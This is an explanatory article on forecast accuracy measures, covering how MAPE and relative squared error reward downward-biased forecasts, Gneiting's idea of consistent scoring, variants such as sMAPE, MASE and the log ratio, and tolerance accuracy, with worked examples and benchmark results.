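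For a given true value, percentage errors penalise overforecasts and underforecasts of the same size equally, though people sometimes explain the incentive to forecast low by saying that they penalise overforecasts more heavily. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of a demand of 10, for which forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an error of 10%. But if the forecast is fixed at 100, an outcome of 50 gives a relative error of 1, while an outcome of 150 gives 0.33. A forecaster who doesn't know which will happen can reduce the expected error by aiming low. The chapter concludes that the influence of small demands on the MAPE gives forecasters an incentive to bias their forecasts downward.

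The bias also affects the choice between models. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, finds that choosing a forecasting method by MAPE systematically favours methods whose predictions are too low, and proposes a measure based on the log ratio instead. In the lognormal example, a model that correctly forecasts the median of every item when the remaining uncertainty is $\sigma = 1$ could improve its scores by scaling down its forecasts, without any new information about the items. Multiplying all its forecasts by 0.37 would cut its expected MAPE from 1.13 to 0.68, and multiplying them by 0.22 would cut its expected MRSE from 5.09 to 0.63.

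### Matching the measure to the forecast

Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either tell forecasters the measure in advance, so that they can optimize their forecasts for it, or ask for a specific feature of the distribution, such as the mean or the median, and use a measure for which that feature is the optimal forecast. Gneiting calls such a measure "consistent" for the feature. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. An evaluator who just asks for "a forecast" and then applies the customary measure can rank an ignorant forecaster above an expert.

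A simulation in the same paper generates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, with a long-run average of about 1. A "statistician" knows how the values arise and forecasts the true expected value for each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The last row of the table gives the scores of a forecaster who also knows the process but gives the optimal forecast for each measure.

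| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | MAPE | Mean error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Optimal for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the statistician on MAPE by a factor of about 18. Values very close to zero are common in this process, so the expected MAPE is infinite for any positive forecast, and the scores are roughly proportional to the forecasts. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and its MAPE is almost exactly 100 times as large. The optimal forecaster forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and gets a MAPE of 1.00.

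The pessimist also narrowly beats the statistician on MAE, by 0.96 to 0.97, because the statistician forecasts the mean and MAE rewards the median. The median of each day's distribution is 0.455 times the mean, and a forecaster who gives the median scores 0.86. Dividing the absolute error by the forecast instead of the true value favors high forecasts instead of low ones, and the optimist wins. In the lognormal example with $\sigma = 1$, the optimal forecast under that measure is 272.

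The simulation is an extreme case, because few evaluators would trust a MAPE of 258,000. But the bias is also large in the lognormal example, where the MAPEs look ordinary. Gneiting concludes that MAPE "tends to support severe underforecasts" and that businesses should reassess whether it suits them.

Gneiting supports the common advice to report several measures only if they are all consistent for the same feature. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. Gneiting notes that no set of estimates can minimise both, since they have different optimal forecasts, and suggests that the Bureau's leadership say which feature it wants. Organisers of forecasting competitions should likewise choose one feature or let each participant submit a separate forecast for each measure.

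Hewamalage and colleagues regularly come across papers at leading AI conferences that use MAPE on plainly unsuitable series because the researchers mistake it for a generic measure of time series error.

Kolassa (2020) made this case to practitioners in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a comment on the M4 competition, one of a long-running series of forecasting contests. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* restates the argument. A forecaster has beliefs, even if only implicit, about the whole range of outcomes, and a point forecast is a "one number summary" of them. Different measures call for different summaries. The summaries for squared and absolute error are the same if the distribution is symmetric, but the summary for MAPE differs from both.

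Hierarchical forecasts cover both a total and its parts, such as a region and its shops. Planners usually want the parts to add up to the total. Expected values always do, but MAPE-optimal forecasts generally don't. Suppose two shops will each sell 50 or 200 units, independently and with equal odds. The MAPE-optimal forecast is 50 for each shop but 250 for their combined sales, so evaluating all three forecasts by MAPE rewards numbers that don't add up.

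Chen and Tan (2018), in *Marked Self-Exciting Point Process Modelling of Information Diffusion on Twitter*, applied the principle to retweets. Their model, MaSEPTiDE, belongs to the same family as TiDeH and SEISMIC. They observed each of 94,254 tweets for 2 to 12 hours and forecast its total number of retweets after seven days. Following earlier work, they first scored the mean of each model's predicted distribution by absolute percentage error. They then pointed out that this measure is not consistent with a mean forecast, and scored the mean by squared error and the median by absolute error.

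Most of the rankings were the same by average percentage error and by RMSE. After two hours of observation, MaSEPTiDE had the lowest average percentage error (26.1%, against 29.3% for SEISMIC and 33.8% for TiDeH) and the lowest RMSE (36.3, against 42.2 and 45.1). Two close comparisons reversed. After eight hours, MaSEPTiDE had a lower average percentage error than TiDeH (14.3% against 15.8%) but a slightly higher RMSE (21.1 against 20.9). After six hours, SEISMIC had a just lower percentage error than TiDeH (21.2% against 21.6%) but a much higher RMSE (33.4 against 29.2). The data set contained only tweets with at least 49 retweets, which keeps small denominators out of the percentage errors and probably explains why the measures mostly agreed. SEISMIC sometimes forecast infinity, so Chen and Tan presumably left some forecasts out of its RMSE.

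Chen and Tan simulated the future of each tweet many times, typically 50 to 100, and took the median total as the forecast. The same simulations could also have produced forecasts suited to percentage error. If $y$ is a simulated total, the median of the totals weighted by $1/y$ would give the MAPE optimum, and the average of $1/y$ divided by the average of $1/y^2$ would give the MRSE optimum. SEISMIC can't be simulated this way because it doesn't specify how retweeting continues after the observation period, which is why Chen and Tan left it out of their comparison of medians.

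### Training on relative error

Training a model means adjusting it to minimise the average of some error, called the loss, on training data. The loss determines which forecast the model learns, just as the evaluator's measure does for a human forecaster. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the mean for each kind of item, and one trained on MAPE learns to forecast the reweighted median.

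MAPE and MRSE are weighted versions of the absolute and squared error, so training on either is weighted regression. If the five items of the running example were training data, the item with a true value of 2 would have 79% of the total weight under MAPE and 96% under MRSE. A model trained this way fits the small items closely and learns little from the large ones.

De Myttenaere and colleagues proved that a model with the lowest expected MAPE always exists, and that minimising MAPE on larger and larger training sets leads to a model that does as well, given some technical conditions on the models. Their proof also requires every true value to be at least some fixed distance from zero. More than one forecast can be best. If the outcome is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, every forecast from 1 to 2 has an expected MAPE of 0.4. By convention, they take the midpoint, 1.5, which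 is below the ordinary median of 2.

They also trained models on MAPE in the simulation described earlier, where they raised a noisy curve by different constants. The table compares the MAPE of these models on 1,000 test points with that of the models they trained on absolute error.

| Constant added to the curve | Trained on absolute error | Trained on MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128.62% | 94.09% |
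| 0.1 | 187.78% | 100.10% |
| 0.5 | 72.27% | 57.47% |
| 1 | 51.39% | 39.53% |
| 2.5 | 10.58% | 10.98% |
| 5 | 4.80% | 4.89% |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Training on MAPE helped a lot when the true values were close to zero and made almost no difference otherwise. Part of the gain came from cases where the outcome could be either positive or negative. There, the model trained on MAPE forecast almost exactly zero, which guarantees an error of about 100%. With a constant of 0.1, forecasting zero everywhere would have beaten both models. The small losses at constants of 2.5 and 5 are probably noise or the result of choosing each model's settings separately.

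Park and Stefanski proposed ways of estimating the MRSE optimum from data and illustrated them by predicting gasoline sales in each county from its population. Their methods use estimates of the mean and variance of $1/Y$. Jones and colleagues avoid assuming a formula for how the outcome depends on the predictor. The simplest version of their approach takes the training items most similar to the new one and computes

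$$\hat{g} = \frac{\sum_i K_i / y_i}{\sum_i K_i / y_i^2},$$

where $K_i$ is larger for more similar items. This is the optimal-forecast formula with averages over neighbours in place of expected values. They prefer a version that fits a weighted straight line through the neighbours, because the simple one is less accurate at the edges of the data.

They also split the expected MRSE into two parts. For a forecast $x$,

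$$\text{expected MRSE} = \left(1 - \frac{E[1/Y]^2}{E[1/Y^2]}\right) + E\left[\frac{1}{Y^2}\right](x - x^*)^2.$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains even with the optimal forecast $x^*$, and equals 0.63 in the lognormal example. A better model can only reduce the second part. Because of the factor $E[1/Y^2]$, the same distance from the optimum adds more error when small outcomes are likely. Their results on how quickly the estimates improve with more data assume that the average of $1/Y^4$ is finite, which is also the condition for the MRSE on a test set to have a finite variance.

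Jones and colleagues tried the method on two parts of a computer operating system, with 27 and 40 software modules, using a measure of each module's complexity to predict how many changes it would need. They judged their curves far better than straight lines that earlier researchers had fitted by minimising absolute relative error. The comparison is based on plots of the fitted curves for a few dozen modules, so it shows that the relationship probably isn't a straight line but is weak evidence of accuracy on new modules.

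A model trained on MRSE has an advantage over one trained on another loss when both are scored on MRSE. Cao and colleagues both trained and scored their retweet model on MRSE, so some of its lead over a competitor trained on a different loss could come from lower forecasts rather than better information. An evaluator could check this by multiplying the competitor's forecasts by a constant, chosen on separate data to minimise MRSE, and comparing the models again.

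### When a low forecast is the right one

Some forecasters have good reasons to forecast low. A grocer, for example, loses more by ordering too much fish and throwing it away than by ordering too little and missing the profit on a few sales. Christoffersen and Diebold found that when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the optimal forecast is biased. The best amount of bias generally changes over time, because it depends on how uncertain the outcome is.

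Relative errors also matter in some fields. De Myttenaere and colleagues cite finance, where people often measure gains and losses relative to the amount invested, and pricing, where customers sometimes respond more to relative than to absolute changes. If a forecaster's actual loss is the percentage error, the forecast that minimizes MAPE is the right one, even if it looks low.

Most costs of overprediction don't have this form, though. Suppose each unit of overprediction costs a fixed amount and each unit of underprediction costs a different fixed amount. The best forecast is then a quantile, a value that the outcome falls below with a given probability. If overprediction costs four times as much, it is the value with a 20% chance of an outcome below it. The MAPE and MRSE optima are also quantiles, so it is possible to work out which cost ratio they imply. For the lognormal distribution,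 the ratio depends on $\sigma$:

| Uncertainty | Cost ratio implied by MAPE | Cost ratio implied by MRSE |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| σ = 1 | 5.3 | 14 |
| σ = 2 | 43 | 740 |

MAPE would suit a grocer whose unsold fish costs about five times as much as a missed sale if demand had a $\sigma$ of 1. For a less predictable product with the same costs, MAPE would reward forecasts suited to a grocer whose unsold stock costs 43 times as much as a missed sale. An evaluator who knows the cost ratio can use it directly to score forecasts, for example by penalizing each unit of overprediction four times as heavily as each unit of underprediction. Gneiting shows that this measure is consistent for the corresponding quantile, and it does not require dividing by the true value.

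## Changes to the formula that limit the damage

Forecasters have proposed many variants of MAPE and MRSE that keep small and large items comparable but prevent a few items from dominating the score. The table applies the main ones to the five-item example. Model A is 5% too high on four items and forecasts 8 for the other, whose true value is 2, while model B is 40% too low on every item.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
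|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, unchanged | 0.640 | 0.400 | B |
| MAPE with a floor of 10 in the denominator | 0.160 | 0.336 | A |
| Symmetric percentage error (sMAPE) | 0.279 | 0.500 | A |
| Weighted percentage error | 0.055 | 0.400 | A |
| Median squared relative error | 0.0025 | 0.160 | A |
| Arctangent percentage error | 0.290 | 0.381 | A |
| UMBRAE, against a constant forecast of 40 | 0.337 | 0.546 | A |
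| Mean absolute log ratio | 0.316 | 0.511 | A |
| Mean squared log ratio | 0.386 | 0.261 | B |

A scores better than B under most of these changes. That alone doesn't make them improvements, because B is still the safer choice for someone who can't tolerate being wrong by a factor of four. Each change also has a drawback, and several still leave some incentive to forecast low.

### A floor in the denominator

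The simplest change stops the denominator from falling below some constant $c$:

$$\frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{\max(|y_i|,\, c)}.$$

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Sensing Regression Model*, used this formula with $c = 10$ to train a neural network for the hard-drive maker Seagate. The network predicts quality measurements of wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips, from sensor readings taken during production. Fan and colleagues chose relative error because the acceptable range for a measurement was usually narrower when the measurement was small. They added the floor to avoid dividing by zero and keep single samples from having too much influence.

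With a floor of 10, A's miss of 6 on the smallest item counts as 0.6 instead of 3. The winner depends on the floor, though. A has the better MAPE with any floor above about 3.7, but the better MRSE only with a floor above about 7.5, so with a floor of 5, A wins on MAPE and B wins on MRSE. The floor is also in the units of the data, so an evaluator who converts dollars to cents has to convert the floor too.

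When the true value is below the floor, the measure is the absolute error divided by a constant. With a floor of 10, forecasting zero for a true value of 2 gives an error of only 0.2, so the floor should be at the size below which the evaluator no longer cares about proportional accuracy. The tiny constants in scikit-learn and TensorFlow are also floors, but they are too small to limit anything. Some evaluators add a constant to the denominator instead. Adding 1 leaves B ahead on the five items, with a score of 0.364 against 0.439 for A. Adding 10 puts A ahead but also halves the error on the item with a true value of 10.

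A floor does little to reduce the incentive to forecast low, because most of the bias comes from outcomes well above the floor. In the lognormal example with a median of 100 and $\sigma = 1$, a floor of 10 raises the optimal forecast from 37 to 38 under MAPE and from 22 to 28 under MRSE.

For evaluation, Fan and colleagues sorted the errors into six groups. The best group has a relative error below 1% or an absolute error below 0.1, the next has limits of 5% or 0.5, and the limits continue up to 100% or 10. Since 0.1 is 1% of 10 and 0.5 is 5% of 10, these are the same as limits of 1%, 5% and so on for the relative error with a floor of 10. On 5,749 test samples of one common type, a network trained on that error had 94.2% of its predictions in the two best groups and 11 predictions in the two worst. A network trained on absolute errors scaled by the factory's control limits had 91.7% in the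 two best groups and 60 predictions in the two worst. The evaluation favours the first network because it uses the same error as that network's training, which could explain some of the advantage.

### The symmetric percentage error

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value, which is the same as doubling the error and dividing by their sum:

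$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2\,|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{|y_i| + |\hat{y}_i|}.$$

A forecast far above the truth also raises the denominator, so no item can score more than 2, or 200%. A's forecast of 8 for a true value of 2 scores 6/5, or 1.2.

sMAPE has no single agreed formula (Chicco et al., 2021, *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*). Some versions leave out the factor of 2, which gives a range of 0 to 100% and halves both scores on the five items, to 0.14 and 0.25. An early version had no absolute values in the denominator, so the result could be negative. Another adds a term to the denominator to deal with true values near zero. Published sMAPE scores are comparable only if they use the same formula.

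sMAPE gives the same score, 0.667, to a forecast of twice the truth and a forecast of half of it, but it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the truth is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 0.667 and a forecast of 150 scores 0.40. *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) tested several measures for this asymmetry on ten made-up observations, with one set of forecasts 10% too high and another 10% too low. Only sMAPE scored the two sets differently, and it rated the low forecasts worse. The M3 competition, a predecessor of M4, used sMAPE as a main measure, and researchers widely criticised sMAPE for this asymmetry.

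When the true value is zero, any nonzero forecast scores 200%, whether it is 0.001 or 10,000, and a forecast of zero gives 0/0. Forecasts with the wrong sign also always score 200%. Chicco et al. give an example in which the true values run from 1 to −10 and the forecasts are arbitrary numbers of the opposite sign, some in the hundreds. For a true value of 1, forecasts of −0.1 and −307 would both score 200%.

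Chicco et al. recommend R² instead, which is 0.996 for A and 0.771 for B. R² can handle individual zeros, but the largest items dominate it, so it can't replace MAPE for an evaluator who wants small items to matter.

### Dividing totals and taking medians

The weighted absolute percentage error divides the total error by the total of the true values:

$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{\sum_i |y_i|}.$$

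Dividing A's total error of 68.5 by the sum of the true values, 1,252, gives 0.055. B's result is 0.40, the same as its MAPE, because B has the same relative error on every item. True values of zero cause no problem unless all of them are zero.

WAPE is the MAE divided by the average true value, so on any one test set it ranks models the same way the MAE does. The item with a true value of 1,000 has 80% of the weight, and the item with a true value of 2 has 0.16%. A model that forecast zero for the three smallest items and was exactly right on the other two would score 0.042 and beat A. WAPE has no units and is easy to explain, but it does not achieve the goal of making small items matter.

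Another option is to take the median of the individual relative errors instead of their mean. The median squared relative error, which the Weibo study in the first section reported next to its MRSE, is 0.0025 for A and 0.16 for B. One huge error has no effect on it. In this example, a second wouldn't either, since A could forecast 10,000 for the item with a true value of 10 and still score 0.0025. In general, almost half of the forecasts can be arbitrarily bad without changing the median. The medians from two test sets also can't be combined into an overall median without the individual errors, whereas an average of two MAPEs, weighted by the number of items, gives the overall MAPE.

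Taking the median of the percentage errors instead of the mean reduces the incentive to forecast low. The best forecast is then the one that requires the narrowest tolerance band to contain half of the outcomes. In the lognormal example with $\sigma = 1$, this forecast is 81, compared with 37 under MAPE.

### Capping each item's error

The arctangent percentage error averages $\arctan(r_i)$ instead of $r_i$. The two are almost the same for small errors (the arctangent of 0.05 is 0.04996). For large errors, the arctangent levels off at $\pi/2$, about 1.57. Any nonzero forecast also scores $\pi/2$ when the true value is zero. A's worst forecast counts as 1.25 instead of 3.

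Forecasting too low still brings a smaller penalty than forecasting too high. A forecast of ten times the truth scores 1.46, a forecast of one-tenth of the truth scores 0.73, and a forecast of zero always scores 0.79. The score also can't be read as a percentage, since an average arctangent of 0.290 doesn't translate into a typical error.

Chen and colleagues cap the error in a different way. They compare each forecast with that of a baseline on the same item. If $e_i$ is the model's error and $e_i^*$ the baseline's, the bounded error is

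$$b_i = \frac{|e_i|}{|e_i| + |e_i^*|},$$

which is 0 for a perfect forecast, 0.5 when the model and the baseline do equally well, and never more than 1. They average these into $\bar{b}$ and report $\bar{b}/(1-\bar{b})$, the unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error (UMBRAE). A result of 1 means that the model is about as good as the baseline.

UMBRAE depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A baseline that always forecasts 40, the median of the five true values, is exactly right for the third item. Both models therefore get the maximum error of 1 on that item, even though A is off by 2 and B by 16. Capping also understates large differences between a model and the baseline. If a model's errors are random, with the same distribution as the baseline's but twice the size, UMBRAE is about 1.67, not 2. Chen and colleagues accept this because capping makes the measure resistant to outliers.

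They also used data from the M3 competition to compare 22 forecasting methods and a naïve forecast, which repeats the last observed value, on 3,003 time series. The ordinary average of the ratio of each method's error to the naïve error made the naïve forecast look best, because the ratio is enormous wherever the naïve forecast is almost exactly right. UMBRAE ranked the naïve forecast last, as did most of the other measures. Removing the most extreme 3% of errors left the UMBRAE ranking unchanged. Nobody knows the true ranking of these methods, so this test can show at most that a measure's ranking is stable. UMBRAE's ranking was also nearly identical to that of an existing measure, the geometric mean of the same error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.995.

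### Scaling by a baseline's past errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed for time series, avoids dividing by single values. It divides each error by the average error that the naïve forecast made over the series' own history, $y_1$ to $y_T$:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\hat{y}_i - y_i|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}.$$

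MASE's denominator is zero only if the series has never changed. It is constant for a single series, so MASE ranks models the same way as MAE. In one test by Chen and colleagues, MASE was the same for two sets of forecasts of a series that rose from 2 to 144. One set was 20% too high throughout. The other had the same absolute errors in reverse order, so its relative errors ranged from 1,440% on the smallest value to 0.2% on the largest.

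When a test set covers many series, MASE gives each its own denominator, so the result depends on how steady each series was. Suppose the five items are next month's sales of five products. If every product's sales have typically changed by 10% from month to month, MASE is ten times MAPE on these items, 6.4 for A and 4.0 for B, and B still wins. If the smallest product's sales have instead typically changed by 3 units, A wins with 0.8 to B's 3.25. Unlike MAPE, MASE accounts for the fact that a miss of 6 on a product that sells 2 is bad if its sales never vary and unremarkable if they often do.

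MASE is easy to misread. In the M3 data, the naïve forecast itself had a MASE of 2.13, although a value above 1 seems to mean that a forecast is worse than the naïve one. This is probably because the test covered forecasts up to six periods ahead, while the denominator uses errors one period ahead. Chen and colleagues also cite Davydenko and Fildes, who found that taking the arithmetic mean of such ratios favors the baseline. If a model has half the baseline's error on one series and twice its error on another, the arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 1.25, but the geometric mean is 1.

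Measuring errors relative to a baseline's can also create an incentive to forecast too high, whereas MAPE favors forecasts that are too low. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* examined ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts. It found that combinations that always came out below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, while those that came out above it ranked higher on errors relative to a baseline.

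### The log ratio

The log ratio of a forecast is

$$L_i = \ln\frac{\hat{y}_i}{y_i} = \ln \hat{y}_i - \ln y_i.$$

The logarithm of the forecast divided by the true value is positive when the forecast is too high, negative when it is too low and zero when it is exactly right. A forecast of twice the true value gives $\ln 2 = 0.693$, and a forecast of half the true value gives $-0.693$. The table shows the values of several measures for four forecasts when the true value is 100.

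| Forecast | Relative error | Squared relative error | Arctangent | sMAPE | Absolute log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 9.00 | 81.00 | 1.46 | 1.64 | 2.30 |

For positive values, an item's sMAPE is $2\tanh(|L|/2)$, where $L$ is the log of the forecast divided by the true value. sMAPE is close to $|L|$ for errors up to about a factor of two, but it stays below 2, while $|L|$ has no upper limit. Both measures penalize a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. For a true value of 100, a forecast of 50 has a log ratio of −0.69 and a forecast of 150 has one of 0.41.

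The mean absolute log ratio is 0.316 for A and 0.511 for B. Taking the exponential gives the typical factor by which each is off, 1.37 for A and 1.67 for B. But if the log ratios are squared first, B has the lower mean, 0.261 against 0.386. A's worst forecast is four times the true value and supplies 99.5% of its total squared log ratio, almost as much as its share of the MRSE. Taking logarithms helps somewhat, since this forecast now counts as much as about 800 forecasts that are 5% too high, compared with 3,600 under MRSE. But it makes no allowance for small true values, so a forecast of 8 for a true value of 2 has the same log ratio as a forecast of 800 for a true value of 200.

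#### The argument for it

Tofallis, who proposed the log ratio to avoid MAPE's bias towards low forecasts, compared the two measures in simulations. Each outcome was a point on a true curve multiplied by a random factor, so the scatter grew with the size of the outcome. Selecting models by log ratio worked far better than selecting them by MAPE. Such data suit the log ratio best, because taking logarithms turns the random factor into an additive error. The simulations are therefore weaker evidence about data in which the noise is about the same size everywhere.

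Tofallis also argues that a model fitted by minimising MAPE doesn't predict any simple statistic. The optimal forecasts for the log ratio are simple statistics. The expected value of $|\ln x - \ln Y|$ is smallest when $\ln x$ is the median of $\ln Y$, and because logarithms preserve order, $x$ is then the median of $Y$. For the squared log ratio, the best $\ln x$ is the mean of $\ln Y$, which makes $x$ the geometric mean of $Y$. In the lognormal example, the median and geometric mean are both 100 for every $\sigma$, whereas the MAPE and MRSE optima fall towards zero as $\sigma$ grows. For the shop that will sell either 50 or 200 units, the best forecast under the squared log ratio is 100. Under the absolute log ratio, every forecast from 50 to 200 is equally good.

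#### What it costs

Neither optimum is the mean, which matters when someone adds up forecasts. Suppose a company forecasts sales of 1,000 products, each lognormal with a median of 100 and $\sigma = 1$. Forecasts that are optimal under the log ratio add up to 100,000 units, but expected sales are about 165,000. For a lognormal outcome, multiplying by $\exp(\sigma^2/2)$ converts the median to the mean, but this requires a good estimate of $\sigma$. The log ratio suits an evaluator who cares about the factor by which a forecast is wrong, but not one who cares about total units or total cost.

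The log ratio is also infinite if either the true value or the forecast is zero. The usual solution for counts is to add 1 to both, which gives the mean squared logarithmic error (MSLE):

$$\text{MSLE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ln(1+\hat{y}_i) - \ln(1+y_i)\big)^2.$$

On the five items, this narrows the gap, but B still scores better, at 0.213 against 0.243. Adding 1 makes little difference to counts in the hundreds, but it largely cancels the effect of the logarithm when the values are below 1. For a true value of 0.02 and a forecast of 0.04, the two logarithms differ by only 0.019, about the same as the absolute error, even though the forecast is twice the true value.

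Results also depend on the base of the logarithm. Some papers use base 2, which makes the MSLE 2.08 times as large as with natural logarithms.

*Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report on models of the Earth's radiation belts, recommends using the median of the log ratios to measure bias. This is 0.049 for A, whose forecasts are typically 5% too high, and −0.511 for B, whose forecasts are 40% too low. For accuracy, the report recommends the "median symmetric accuracy", which is the exponential of the median absolute log ratio, minus 1. This converts the log ratio back into a percentage, giving 5% for A and 67% for B, because the true value is 1.67 times B's forecast. However, A's bad forecast has no effect on the result.

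### Percentage errors of logarithms

The first section mentioned a "MAPE" that some papers on the spread of posts compute from logarithms. In *On Your Mark, Get Set, Predict!*, where $P$ is the number of further shares and $\hat{P}$ the forecast, "MAPE" is the average of

$$\frac{|\log_2(P+2) - \log_2(\hat{P}+2)|}{\log_2(P+2)}.$$

If a post gets 1,000 shares and the forecast is 2,000, the ordinary relative error is 100%, but the error under this measure is only 10%. Unlike the log ratio, this measure gives different errors to forecasts that are wrong by the same factor. A forecast of 20 for a true value of 10 is also twice the truth, but its error is 24%.

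On Twitter data with one day of observation, the paper's own model, ConCat, had a "MAPE" of 0.360, calculated on the logarithmic scale. Its MSLE, in base 2, was 3.77. The square root of that is 1.94, which corresponds to being off by a factor of $2^{1.94}$, or about 3.8. A few large misses raise this figure, but the forecasts were clearly much further from the truth than an error of 36% would suggest.

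Dividing by the logarithm also brings back the problem of small denominators in a milder form. On the Weibo data, extending the observation period from half an hour to an hour improved ConCat's MSLE from 2.18 to 2.07 but raised its "MAPE" from 0.246 to 0.270. The paper explains that fewer shares remain to be predicted after a longer observation period, so the denominator is smaller. The two measures also sometimes rank models differently. On the one-day Twitter data, of two earlier models, CasFlow had a better MSLE than CTCP (4.78 against 5.40) but a worse "MAPE" (0.415 against 0.376).

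### Recent benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on any one of these changes. Of the work described earlier, the running-time benchmark keeps MAPE and adds a tolerance band, and the GPU-kernel study uses only tolerance accuracy. *NGDBench* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses four of the measures in this section.

NGDBench tests how well systems built on language models answer questions about a database into which Li and colleagues have introduced errors. Some answers are counts, sums or averages, which vary enormously in size. They score these with the median relative error, the MSLE and the sMAPE on its 0–200% scale. For questions asked after a series of changes to the database, they replace the median relative error with the mean absolute log ratio, adding $10^{-6}$ to both the forecast and the true value.

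The results show how far these measures can disagree. On questions about a social network whose correct answers the introduced errors had not changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex, which answers by writing database queries, had a median relative error of 0.000, an MSLE of 3.060 and an sMAPE of 0.615. GraphRAG, which retrieves a few relevant records and has a language model answer from them, had a much better MSLE of 0.480 but an sMAPE of 1.998, close to the maximum of 2. A system would get these scores by answering 0 to nearly every question whose true answer was 1, and GraphRAG probably did so. Each such answer has a squared log error of only $(\ln 2)^2 \approx 0.480$ but the maximum sMAPE.

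GPT-5.1-Codex's median of 0.000 means that at least about half of its answers were exactly right, but its MSLE implies that some of the others were far off. Readers need both numbers to see this. On biomedical questions of the same kind, its median was again 0.000 and its MSLE was 11.5.

The constant of $10^{-6}$ has a large effect on the mean absolute log ratio. Li and colleagues describe this measure as robust to outliers, but if the true value is 10 and a system answers 0, the log ratio is $\ln(10/10^{-6})$, or about 16. If a fifth of a system's answers had this error and the rest were perfect, its average would be 3.2. The three strongest query-writing models scored between 2.7 and 3.0 on the financial data, so a minority of zero answers could account for most of their error. With a constant of 1, the log ratio for the same answer would be 2.4.

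## How tolerance accuracy works

Most modified versions of MAPE and MRSE still average errors of different sizes, so larger errors affect the score more. Tolerance accuracy turns each error into a 1 or a 0 before averaging. With τ = 0.1, model A's scores on the five items are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.8.

Each item scores 0 or 1, so changing one forecast moves the average by $1/n$ or not at all. On a test set of 1,000 items, one very wrong forecast lowers tolerance accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If A forecast 8,000 instead of 8 for the true value of 2, its MAPE would rise from 0.64 to about 800 and its MRSE from 1.8 to about 3.2 million, but its tolerance accuracy would still be 0.8.

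This limit also ensures that the expected score is finite for any distribution, whereas expected MRSE can be infinite when outcomes near zero are likely enough. If the test items are independent and the true share of correct forecasts is $p$, the standard error of the estimated share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 items.

Tolerance accuracy also makes unusable forecasts easier to handle. SEISMIC, one of the retweet models described earlier, sometimes forecasts infinity, which makes any average of its errors infinite unless the evaluator leaves those items out. Tolerance accuracy counts an infinite forecast as a miss. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models with questions about aerial images, gives a score of zero to answers that its scoring program can't read as a valid number.

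Although a few bad forecasts have little effect on tolerance accuracy, a small shift in many forecasts can change it sharply. At τ = 0.4, a model that always forecasts 61% of the true value scores 1 and one that always forecasts 59% scores 0, even though their MAPEs are close, at 0.39 and 0.41.

### What the score leaves out

At τ = 0.5, forecasts that are 51% and 5,000% off both count as wrong, while a perfect forecast and one that is 49% off both count as right. The table shows four versions of model A, which differ in their forecast for the smallest item, whose true value is 2, and in how far their other four forecasts are above the true values.

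| Forecast for the true value of 2 | Error on the other four items | MAPE | MRSE | Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 0.600 | 1.800 | 0.8 |
| 8 (model A) | 5% | 0.640 | 1.802 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 49% | 0.992 | 1.992 | 0.8 |
| 8,000 | 5% | 799.84 | 3,198,400 | 0.8 |

A's MRSE of 1.802 does not show that four of A's five forecasts are nearly right. It would be almost the same if those four were perfect, and only about a tenth higher if they were all 49% too high. The tolerance accuracy of 0.8 shows that four forecasts are acceptable, but not how far off the fifth is. The fifth is four times the true value, and the tolerance accuracy would be the same if it were four thousand times the true value.

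Moving a forecast closer to the true value doesn't improve its tolerance accuracy unless the forecast enters the band, so a forecaster scored only on this measure has no reason to limit its errors on items that are hard to get right. The measure is also a poor training loss. Models usually learn by making small adjustments that reduce the loss, and a small adjustment to a forecast almost never changes a score of 0 or 1. *From #Jobsearch to #Mask* trains its model on MRSE and uses the share of wrong predictions only for evaluation, as do Cao and colleagues. One remedy is to give partial credit inside the band, and *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* reports such a score alongside the all-or-nothing one.

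### Why papers report both kinds of measure

Papers often report tolerance accuracy together with an average error because each measures something the other doesn't. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020), which reviews work on how posts spread, lists 12 papers that use tolerance accuracy, nine of which it also lists under MAPE.

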